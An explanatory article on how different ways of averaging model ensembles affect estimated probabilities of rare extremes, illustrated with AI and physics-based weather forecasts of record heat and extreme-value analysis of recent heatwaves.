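# Does averaging an ensemble of models systematically understate catastrophic tail risks?

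## Ways of averaging models and their effect on a rare event

Forecasters often combine several models instead of choosing one. Statisticians call the set of models an ensemble and each model a member. The members may be neural networks that started training from different random numbers, rival scientific models of the same earthquake fault, or the judgements of a group of experts. Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses in a 1906 contest to guess the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger made combining forecasts a field of research. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed fifty years of this work in *Forecast combinations* and found that a plain average with equal weights is hard to beat. They also found that 13.8 per cent of the forecasting papers of 2021 dealt with the subject.

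Most of that work concerns point forecasts, which are single predicted values without probabilities. Disaster planners need the probability of an outcome beyond some extreme level. The worry is that averaging an ensemble lowers this probability when only one of its models assigns the disaster a substantial chance.

The effect of averaging on a rare event depends on whether forecasters average predicted values, probabilities, quantiles or odds. The choice matters little for everyday probabilities, but the gap between methods widens as the event gets rarer. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) imagine three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10, 25 and 70 per cent. The mean is 35 per cent, the median is 25, and an average of the odds on a logarithmic scale gives 31. For two models at 0.1 and 50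 per cent, the mean is 25 per cent, while *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) notes that the logarithmic method gives about 3.

### Tail probability, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible values of an outcome Y. Its distribution function F(x) is the probability that Y is at most x. The inverse of F, the quantile function F⁻¹(u), gives the value that Y stays below with probability u. The tail probability at a threshold t is 1 − F(t), the probability that Y exceeds t.

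A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. The usual check computes F(y) for each past forecast, where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome that occurred. For calibrated forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they pile up at both ends, outcomes fell in the tails of the forecasts more often than predicted. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, call such forecasts underdispersed. They call forecasts overdispersed when the values bunch in the middle, which happens when the forecasts are too wide.

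A forecast can pass this check and still have an unreliable tail. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that, at extreme thresholds, exceedances happen as often as the forecast implies and their sizes follow the forecast distribution. A forecast can meet one condition and fail the other. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome follows an exponential distribution whose scale changes from one occasion to the next, and the forecaster draws a scale at random from the right range without knowing the true one. Over many occasions, the forecaster's average tail probability is exactly right at every threshold. But the largest outcomes come when the true scale is large, and on those occasions the forecaster's scale is only a typical one, so the forecast sizes are far too small.

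A proper scoring rule measures accuracy so that forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting their honest probabilities. Allen and colleagues build on an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) defines tail calibration by applying the two conditions at one chosen threshold. This is easier to test, but a test still needs enough outcomes beyond the threshold.

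Uncertainty about a rare event comes from chance in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty) and from not knowing the right model (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both, but only the doubt about the word can be removed, by looking it up in a dictionary.

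Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the members of an ensemble disagree, but the term can also mean the number of models that remain possible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner who has narrowed the field to two models, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty here is at its maximum under the first definition and close to zero under the second. The spread of an ensemble measures disagreement only among the models that somebody built.

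### One rare event under each method

Suppose five models have equal weights. Four of them give Y a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fifth gives it a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The rare event is Y above 5. Its probability is 2.9 in 10 million under each of the narrow models, where 5 is five standard deviations above the mean, and 6.2 in 1,000 under the wide model, where 5 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

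Output averaging takes the mean of the members' single predicted values:

ȳ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The output average is a weighted mean of the models' predictions, with positive weights w that add up to 1. All five models predict 0, so the average is 0 and gives no information about the chance of exceeding 5. In some ensembles, each member instead simulates one possible outcome. Suppose an analyst averages one independent draw from each of the five models and asks how often that average exceeds 5. The average has variance (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/25 = 0.32 and standard deviation 0.57, so the threshold is almost nine standard deviations away and the probability of exceeding it is about 5 in 10¹⁹. High and low draws cancel, and the result is the chance of an extreme average, which is a different event from an extreme outcome.

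A linear pool averages the members' probabilities:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The same rule holds for tail probabilities. Here the pool gives 0.8 × 0.00000029 + 0.2 × 0.0062, or about 1.2 in 1,000, almost all of it from the wide model. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes Bayesian model averaging as a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities of the models given the data.

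A linear pool's tail probability is the weighted average of its members' tail probabilities. Let p be the highest of these and w the weight of the member that gives it. The pool's probability is at least w × p, because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative, and at most p, because the weights add up to 1. With five equal weights, it is therefore at least one-fifth of the highest member's probability, and in the example it is almost exactly one-fifth. If every member's tail probability is too low, the pool's is too low as well, whatever the weights.

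Quantile averaging works sideways. At each probability level u it averages the values that the members give for that level:

F⁻¹(u) = w₁F₁⁻¹(u) + w₂F₂⁻¹(u) + … + wₙFₙ⁻¹(u)

An outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 3.09 under the narrow models and 6.18 under the wide one. This level is 3.71 under the quantile average and about 5.15 under the linear pool. Averaging the quantiles of normal distributions gives another normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the mean of theirs, here 1.2. Under the quantile average, an outcome above 5 therefore has a probability of 1.5 in 100,000, one-eightieth of its probability under the linear pool.

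*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows how quantile averaging relates to averaging simulations. The quantile average is the distribution of the mean of one draw from each member when all the draws fall at the same percentile of their own distributions. In the example, the probability is 5 in 10¹⁹ with independent draws and 1.5 in 100,000 with draws at the same percentile. Simulations that share part of their input would give a probability somewhere between.

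The logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the members' probability densities f, the curves whose area gives probability, and rescales the result by a constant c so that the total is 1:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

For a yes-or-no event, logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds. A logarithmic pool of normal distributions is also normal, and its precision (one divided by the variance) is the weighted mean of the members' precisions. In the example, the precision is (4 × 1 + 0.25)/5 = 0.85, which gives a standard deviation of 1.08 and a tail probability of 2 in a million. Averaging the log odds of the event directly gives 2.1 in a million. The two methods nearly agree here but can differ in other cases.

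With the logarithmic pool, unlike the linear pool, updating each member on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. But if a single member gives the event a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero. Neyman and Roughgarden connect the choice of pool to the rule used to score forecasts. The linear pool corresponds to the quadratic score, under which probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 are almost the same, and the logarithmic pool corresponds to the logarithmic score, under which they are very different. Forecasters disagree about which pool suits small probabilities of catastrophe.

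Median aggregation uses the middle of the members' probabilities at each threshold. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, taking medians of probabilities or of quantiles gives the same distribution under certain conditions. If four of the five models are identical and narrow, the median is the narrow model, and the tail probability is 3 in 10 million. The median can also jump if two of the narrow models change to a standard deviation of 2. The wide models would then be the majority, and the median would rise more than 20,000-fold, to 6.2 in 1,000. The linear pool would only triple, to 3.7 in 1,000.

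| Method | Standard deviation of the result | Probability of an outcome above 5 | Average wait, with one outcome a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.26 | 1.2 in 1,000 | 2.2 years |
| Quantile average | 1.20 | 1.5 in 100,000 | 180 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.08 | 2 in a million | 1,400 years |
| Median | 1.00 | 3 in 10 million | 9,600 years |
| Mean of one independent draw from each | 0.57 | 5 in 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁵ years |

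### Why the linear pool is wider

The standard deviations in the table look much alike for the first three methods, and the tail probabilities do not. Part of the explanation is a formula for the variance of a linear pool, which Cooke derives for equal weights:

variance of the pool = mean of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first term is the spread due to chance within each member's forecast, and the second is the spread due to differences between the members' means. In the five-model example all the means are 0, so the second term is 0 and the variance is (4 × 1 + 4)/5 = 1.6. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, give an example in which the means differ. Their two normal forecasts have means of −0.15 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.1. The linear pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.18, while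 the quantile average is a single normal curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An outcome above 0.3 has a probability of 3.3 per cent under the linear pool and 0.13 per cent under the quantile average. Moving the two forecasts further apart would widen the linear pool but not the quantile average.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that, with the same members and weights, the quantile average always has the same mean as the linear pool and never has a larger variance.

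A distribution with a smaller variance can still give a higher probability of exceeding some thresholds. In the five-model example, an outcome above 1 has a probability of 20.2 per cent under the quantile average and 18.9 per cent under the linear pool. Further out, the order reverses and the gap grows quickly. The linear pool's probability is 80 times that of the quantile average at a threshold of 5, and 940 times at 6. The linear pool also has a much heavier tail than a normal distribution with the same variance of 1.6, which would put only 3.9 in 100,000 above 5, about one thirtieth of the pool's figure.

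A proposition in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the linear pool and the quantile average of two members, one with a heavier tail than the other. Far enough out, the linear pool's density is a fixed fraction of the heavier member's, and the quantile average's density is negligible by comparison. The result for the quantile average requires the logarithm of the heavier member's density to be concave, as it is for normal and exponential distributions. This excludes the heaviest tails, which fall as a power of the threshold. Suppose the heavier member has weight 0.2 and its tail probability falls with the cube of the threshold. Far out, the quantile average's tail probability is then 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of that member's, while the linear pool's is 20 per cent. The quantile average is still much lower, but its ratio to the linear pool levels off at 4 per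 cent instead of falling towards zero.

Whether the quantile average's narrower distribution is better depends on the members. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, and the quantile average beat the linear pool even where the pool was already too narrow. Cooke found the opposite in a database of 49 studies, in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities whose true values the organisers knew. A statistical test at the 5 per cent level rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in 2. The same test rejected about three quarters of the individual experts, so most of them judged their own uncertainty poorly, and the linear pool's extra width helped. Taylor and Meng list further comparisons, on electricity prices and wave heights, that variously favour the quantile average, the linear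 pool or neither.

None of this evidence covers the far tail. Each of Cooke's studies checked between 7 and 21 known quantities, mostly against 90 per cent ranges. That is enough to detect ranges that are much too narrow, but far too little to test a probability of one in a thousand.

### Too low compared with the members, or with the world

The claim that an averaged model understates a risk can mean that its tail probability is lower than its members' tail probabilities, which are naturally summarized by their weighted average. Arithmetic is enough to check this. The claim can also mean that the averaged model's tail probability is lower than the event's actual frequency, and checking that takes data or an argument about which members to trust.

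The linear pool never understates the risk relative to its members, because it equals their average probability. In the example, the quantile average is lower than this by a factor of 80, the logarithmic pool by about 600 and the median by about 4,300. Whether a method understates the true risk depends on which model is right. If the wide model is right, the linear pool is too low by a factor of five, the quantile average by 400 and the median by more than 20,000. If the narrow models are right, the median is exact and the linear pool is 4,300 times too high. The argument for the linear pool is that its weights can represent each model's chance of being right. If the wide model were right in one of every five such situations, and the narrow models in the rest, events above 5 would happen exactly as often overall as the linear pool implies. This argument fails if the weights are wrong.

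Averaging perfectly calibrated models can also understate the risk on the most dangerous days. Suppose two warning signs each appear on one day in ten, independently of each other. The probability of an accident is 0.1 per cent on days with neither sign, 1 per cent with one and 10 per cent with both. One model uses only the first sign and the other only the second. Each gives 1.9 per cent when its sign is present and 0.19 per cent when it is absent, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their linear pool is right on average over all days, but it gives 1.9 per cent on days with both signs, when the true probability is 10 per cent, and 0.19 per cent on days with neither, when it is 0.1 per cent. The logarithmic pool and the median also give 1.9 per cent on days with both signs, because both models give that figure.

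Gneiting and Ranjan proved that a linear pool of differing members is overdispersed whenever each member has the right spread. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extended the result to a broad family of accuracy measures. If each member's stated uncertainty matches its accuracy on these measures, the pool is more accurate than its own stated uncertainty implies, and the gap grows as the members disagree more. He also proved that quantile averaging does not preserve full calibration, though its excess width is smaller than the linear pool's. In the accident example, excess width means that the probabilities stay too close to the middle.

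The remedy there is to combine the evidence behind the forecasts instead of averaging the forecasts. Koliander and colleagues give a formula for members that start from the same initial probability and whose observations are independent once the true answer is fixed. It multiplies the members' probabilities and divides out the shared initial probability. In the accident example, where this independence holds only roughly, the formula gives 9.4 per cent on days with both signs, close to the true 10. Using it requires knowing what information the members have in common, which forecasters seldom know. If both models had used the same sign, multiplying would count one piece of evidence twice and overstate the danger.

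The hardest case is an error that all the members share. If the true standard deviation in the five-model example were 3, an outcome above 5 would have a probability of 4.8 per cent. The linear pool's estimate would be too low by a factor of almost 40, and the wide model's by a factor of nearly 8. More data may not expose such an error. A theorem in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) concerns a hidden yes-or-no fact that decides the outcome but never shows up in data from ordinary use. However much of that data a learner collects, its uncertainty stays at that of a fair coin, although a single observation of a different kind would remove it. Members that learn only from the ordinary data all lack the same information, so their agreement is no evidence that the risk is small.

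## Record heat in AI weather forecasts

Weather services can check a forecast within days, so weather is a good test of whether averaged forecasts understate extremes. Traditional physics-based models start from an estimate of the present atmosphere and solve equations for how it will move. Over the past few years, several companies and research groups have trained neural networks to do the same job using ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The networks produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, and many now match or beat the physics models on average accuracy. But they all learn from the same few decades, and a record for a given place and month is by definition more extreme than anything in those decades.

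Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three of these networks on records: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Each predicts one value per place and time. The researchers compared them with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from a physics model. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any value beyond these limits in a test year as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but far fewer separate events, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

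Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature with a smaller root mean square error than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made), and all three networks predicted wind better than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at the shortest lead times, and the pattern was the same in 2018. The networks forecast too few records, and the temperatures they predicted were too low in record heat and too high in record cold. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES underpredicted record heat and wind only slightly, and its error for record cold hardly changed with the margin.

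The three networks also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because of biases from their common training data, so averaging their outputs would have recovered few of the missing records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, a limit that physical equations do not have. Erich Fischer, one of the team, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

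### Why the networks fall short of records

Part of the shortfall follows from the way developers train such networks. The usual training adjusts the network until its average squared error is as small as possible. For a predicted value x and an uncertain outcome Y, the expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = variance of Y + (x − mean of Y)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when x is the conditional mean of Y. This is the average of Y over all the weather that could still happen, given what is known when the forecast is issued.

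Suppose a town's record high is 40 °C, and tomorrow has an 80 per cent chance of cloud with a high of 36 °C and a 20 per cent chance of sun with a high of 42 °C. The conditional mean is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 42 = 37.2 °C. Its expected squared error is 5.8, against 7.2 for a forecast of 36 °C and 28.8 for a forecast of 42 °C. A network that has learned perfectly to minimise squared error will therefore predict 37.2 °C, even though the high will be either 36 °C or 42 °C. The record falls on one in five such days, but the network never forecasts it. Training on absolute error instead would give the median, here 36 °C. This is output averaging, as in the five-model example, except that a single network averages over possible weather outcomes instead of over ensemble members.

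The errors can grow in a straight line for the same reason. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated outcomes with variance 1, one third of which a perfect forecaster could predict, while the rest was chance. When the outcome is y, the perfect forecast, which is the conditional mean, averages only y/3. It therefore falls short by 1 on average when the outcome is 1.5 and by 2 when it is 3. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weather, that even an ideal forecast of the mean undershoots more as the observed records get more extreme. The growing error therefore does not prove that a network cannot extrapolate.

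Averaging does not explain the whole gap, however. HRES is a single run of a physical model. Suppose that in the example its run gave 42 degrees one time in five, independently of the actual weather. On record days it would be wrong by 6 degrees four times out of five, a root mean square error of 5.4 degrees, compared with 4.8 for the conditional mean. For any distribution, a random draw has a larger squared error on average than the mean does. To have smaller errors on records, HRES must therefore either reflect information about the day that the networks lack or lean towards extremes. The lead times also suggest that averaging is not the only cause, because the gap was widest a day or two ahead, when the possible weathers differ little and averaging should add little error.

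One way to separate the information in forecasts from their caution is to recalibrate every model in the same way. A forecast of 37.2°C is useful to someone who knows that one in five such forecasts has preceded a 42°C day. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) turned each model's predicted values into probabilities by fitting them to the weather that followed, assuming only that higher forecasts should mean higher outcomes. After this recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on the monthly records of 2020 for every variable and lead time, judged against ERA5. This result measures the forecasts' potential, because the fit used outcomes from the same year. A fit to the years that define the old records would give every new record a probability of zero.

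### Scoring only the days with records

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison included only cases in which a record occurred. A forecaster who always predicts a record does well on such a test. In the two-outcome example, a forecaster who says 42 every day makes no error on record days. Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in their simulation by adding 2.5 to every perfect forecast. This raised the mean squared error over all 10,000 cases from 0.67 to 6.96, but lowered it on the largest 5 per cent of outcomes from 2.12 to 1.61.

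The threshold-weighted score avoids this by counting every day while looking only at temperatures above a threshold t, which here is the old record:

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, taken over all z above t

For each temperature z above the record, F(z) is the forecast probability of staying at or below z, and the other term is 1 if the outcome y stayed at or below z and 0 if it didn't. The score adds up the squared differences between the two, and lower is better. In the example, only the two degrees between 40 and 42 count towards the score. An honest forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of staying below them. It scores 0.2² × 2 = 0.08 on a 36-degree day and 0.8² × 2 = 1.28 on a 42-degree day, for an average of 0.32 over all days.

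| Forecast for the example town | Mean squared error, record days | Mean squared error, all days | Threshold-weighted score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 42 | 0 | 28.8 | 1.60 |
| A random run, 42 one time in five | 28.8 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Always 37.2, the conditional mean | 23.0 | 5.8 | 0.40 |
| 20 per cent chance of 42, 80 per cent of 36 | 23.0 (as its mean) | 5.8 (as its mean) | 0.32 |

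Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added tests that count false alarms. HRES still did better, both in the trade-off between false alarms and missed records and on the smaller set of cases where it and GraphCast had each forecast a record. Zhongwei Zhang, who led that study, later worked on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), which started HRES and three AI models from the same estimates of the atmosphere in 2022 and checked them against the same data. HRES tended to do better when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally did better on weighted scores over all cases. The AI models erred mostly by missing records, and HRES mostly by raising false alarms.

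The weighted scores also favor some kinds of forecast. One of them, a threshold-weighted squared error, penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favors cautious forecasts. After recalibration, HRES was best at short lead times but lost its consistent lead at longer ones. HRES therefore seems to have had both better information a day or so ahead and a greater tendency to forecast extremes.

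### Probabilistic networks and the physics ensemble

All of these AI models issue a single value. They were already an "older generation" by April 2026, according to Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the study who spoke to Tandon. Newer networks generate many possible forecasts for the same day, and the share that exceeds the old record serves as the probability of a new one. This is a linear pool with equal weights. Zhang and colleagues expected these networks to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same archive.

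In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared two Google systems with ECMWF's physics ensemble, which runs the same model 50 times from slightly different starting points. WeatherNext 2 has 64 members, and WeatherGen, which builds on the earlier GenCast, has 56. The researchers also corrected the physics ensemble statistically, as weather services do before issuing a forecast. This post-processing fitted a normal distribution for each place and lead time, using the ensemble's errors from 2018 and 2019.

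| Forecast | Records above every member | Observed records divided by forecast records, three days ahead | Improvement in Brier score on records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | baseline |
| Physics ensemble after post-processing | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The third column measures the occurrence part of tail calibration. A ratio of 1.48 means that for every 100 records that occurred, the physics ensemble's probabilities added up to 68. For WeatherNext 2 they added up to about 103, and for the post-processed ensemble to 139. The physics members were too similar. At short lead times their spread was only 65 to 70 per cent of the typical error of their mean, and the observed value was above all of them far more often than below all of them. A linear pool cannot correct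 a shortfall that all its members share. Post-processing widened the forecasts, but Wessel and colleagues suspect that the tail of the normal distribution is too heavy for record heat.

The other half of tail calibration concerns the size of a record once it happens. For an outcome y above the threshold t, the test computes

[F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

Suppose a forecast gives a 10 per cent chance of passing 40 °C and a 2 per cent chance of passing 42 °C. If the temperature peaks at exactly 42 °C, the value is (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8. Over many records, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For both networks, the largest departure from an even spread was below 0.02. Allen and colleagues show that a forecast that halved every tail probability would still pass this test, so the occurrence ratio is also needed.

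The share of record temperatures that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast is weaker evidence, because it counts only days when a record was broken. The post-processed ensemble does as well as WeatherNext 2 on this measure, even though it forecasts far too many records. Even a perfect 50-member ensemble would miss some records. If a record has a true probability of 1 per cent, all 50 members will fall short of it about 60 per cent of the time, which is one reason to run ensembles with thousands of members.

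Scores that count every day do show a difference between the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The two networks beat the physics ensemble on this score and on the threshold-weighted score at every lead time and threshold. Their margin shrank from about 30 per cent at 12 hours to between 14 and 18 per cent at five days. They also beat the post-processed ensemble in all but one of 280 comparisons.

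During the July 2022 heatwave, London broke its temperature record for the month on 19 July. All 50 members of the physics ensemble forecast too low a temperature both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the networks, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to values near the observed one. In Brussels, the networks forecast too much heat at first but later corrected this, while the physics ensemble's forecasts stayed too low throughout.

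The networks' mean forecasts still fell short. On record days, the error of the ensemble mean was 1.4 to 2.9 degrees for the networks and the post-processed ensemble, depending on lead time, and 2.8 to 4.1 degrees for the raw physics ensemble. The HRES forecast was higher than the physics ensemble's mean in more than 80 per cent of these cases. Reducing any of these ensembles to its mean would lose much of the warning in its members.

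### Limits of the reply

How the networks compare with the physics ensemble depends on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts mainly against the analysis from which HRES starts, which is ECMWF's operational estimate of the current weather. That analysis has 795,818 record cases in 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the networks lost most of their lead, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score on records three days ahead. In 2020, the older GenCast, which Google trained on ERA5 alone, clearly beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the HRES analysis.

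Readings from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check, though both reconstructions also use station data. At these stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours. But 50 to 52 per cent of station records exceeded every forecast in the networks' ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a forecast for a grid cell many kilometres wide smooths out local peaks.

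Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, checked GenCast and two other probabilistic systems against ERA5 from 2022 to 2024. The systems' 90 per cent ranges were generally too narrow, and they did worse on days above the 95th percentile of the local climate. Wessel and colleagues also found too little spread in the networks when they checked them against ERA5. The result for the hottest days is hard to interpret because it again selects days by their outcome. A forecast that always gave the local climate distribution for the date would be perfectly calibrated, but its 90 per cent range would end at the 95th percentile and so contain none of those days.

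Wessel and colleagues studied one year, one variable and lead times up to five days. Van Velthoven and colleagues add cold and wind and extend the lead time to ten days, but also only for 2022. Measured against ERA5, the four AI ensembles they tested beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time, even far beyond the old records. On wind, their lead shrank as the records got more extreme and the forecasts longer. The AI ensembles did better on heat partly because the physics ensemble gave too much probability to the most extreme records, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it gave too little. The two studies used different grids, record periods and reference data, so the ratio of 1.48 should not be read as a fixed property of the physics model. ECMWF has also refined that ensemble's resolution since 2022.

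The reply does not overturn Zhang and colleagues' basic observation that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast too few records, so anyone who uses their output as it stands will get too few warnings. It does not cover record wind, which Zhang and colleagues tested on single-value networks and Van Velthoven and colleagues on probabilistic ones, or extreme rain, which all three studies left out. It also does not settle whether networks can extrapolate, since a heat record in one town may resemble weather in the training data for another. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they point to a more direct test, which is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the network and see whether it can still forecast them.

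## The heat of summer 2023: extreme-value fits and huge ensembles

Few past events resemble a record, so forecasters need a way to go beyond their data. Statisticians fit a curve to the largest observed values and extend it. Another approach is to simulate the weather thousands of times with neural networks, which take little compute to run, and count how often the extreme occurs. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on what was then the hottest summer on record.

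### The tail index and the upper bound

Take the highest temperature of each year at one place. According to extreme-value theory, maxima over long enough blocks of data, once shifted and rescaled, can settle into only one family of shapes, the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(x) is the probability that the year's maximum is at most x. The location μ sets the typical level of the maxima, and the scale σ sets how much they vary. The tail index ξ, which many papers call the shape parameter, sets how slowly the probability falls as the maxima get higher.

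The generalized Pareto distribution covers every value above a high threshold instead of one maximum per year. It gives the probability that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y:

S(y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Both distributions have the same ξ for the same data, but their scales differ. At ξ = 0 the second formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Far from the threshold, the index matters most. With a scale of 1 and an index of 0, each further unit cuts the probability by a factor of 2.7. With an index of 0.5, doubling a large y cuts the probability only to about a quarter. With a negative index, the probability reaches zero at a finite point, which for the GEV distribution is μ + σ/|ξ|.

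Temperature maxima usually have a negative index ξ, which implies an upper bound, and the atmosphere limits how hot a place can get. But the calculated bound is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a region's annual maxima have a location of 31 °C and a scale of 1.8 °C. The bound is 35.5 °C if ξ is −0.4 and 40 °C if ξ is −0.2. A few decades of annual maxima are seldom enough to estimate ξ that precisely.

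### A heatwave above the bound

In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke all-time records, in some cities by about 5 °C. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) attributes the heat to a strong ridge of high pressure, clear skies near the summer solstice, sinking air, and winds that kept cool sea air away. The heat caused between several hundred and more than a thousand excess deaths.

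Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The highest value in 2021 was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C. They fitted the years before 2021 with a GEV distribution whose location parameter rises with global temperature. The fit described those years very well, but its extreme-value index was about −0.4 and its upper bound was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C, so the 2021 heatwave was impossible under it.

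They then tried two other fits. When they rejected every distribution whose upper bound lay below 39.7 °C, the index rose to about −0.2, the fit to earlier years was noticeably worse, and the heatwave was still rarer than once in 10,000 years. When they added 2021 to the data, the estimate became once in about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100 years. They adopted this last figure but found none of the three fits fully satisfying. Their estimate of the annual probability was zero, less than 1 in 10,000 or about 1 in 1,000, depending on how they treated a single data point.

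Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, found the same failure at individual weather stations. Adding 2021 raised the bounds far enough but made the distributions fit the data poorly. They concluded that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution than those of earlier summers, because a rare combination of weather patterns produced them. If so, no curve fitted to ordinary summers could have given the right probability. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) also holds that these methods cannot quantify how rare the event was.

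Philip and colleagues also considered whether the heatwave was "really bad luck". It affected about 1.5 per cent of the world's land, so there are about 60 areas of that size where a similar heatwave could happen. If each has one every 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years. Scientists study the places where extremes have happened, so an event that looks nearly impossible for the region studied may be unremarkable for the planet.

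### 7,424 forecasts a day

Simulation avoids having to choose a curve, but physics models take too much computing to run thousands of times. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) instead trained 29 neural networks on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016. The networks form a deep ensemble: they have the same design and differ only in the random numbers their training started from. For each network, they generated 128 small disturbances of the kind that grow fastest in its forecasts. They added each disturbance to the estimated state of the atmosphere and subtracted it, which gave 256 starting points per network.

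In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran 15-day forecasts with all 7,424 members (29 × 256), starting from each day of June, July and August 2023. The full set took about three days on 256 graphics processors.

The networks learned by minimising squared error, which pushes a forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. But they forecast only six hours at a time, over which the possible outcomes differ little, and repeat that step to reach day ten. In Part I, the ensemble average lost fine detail as the lead time grew, while individual members kept theirs. Each member is somewhat blurred compared with a physics forecast but is still a possible state of the weather.

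In a forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, ten days ahead, 1,340 of the 7,424 members exceeded the local threshold for extreme heat, a pooled probability of 18 per cent. Averaging the members would have produced a single temperature, probably below the threshold, since more than four fifths of them were below it.

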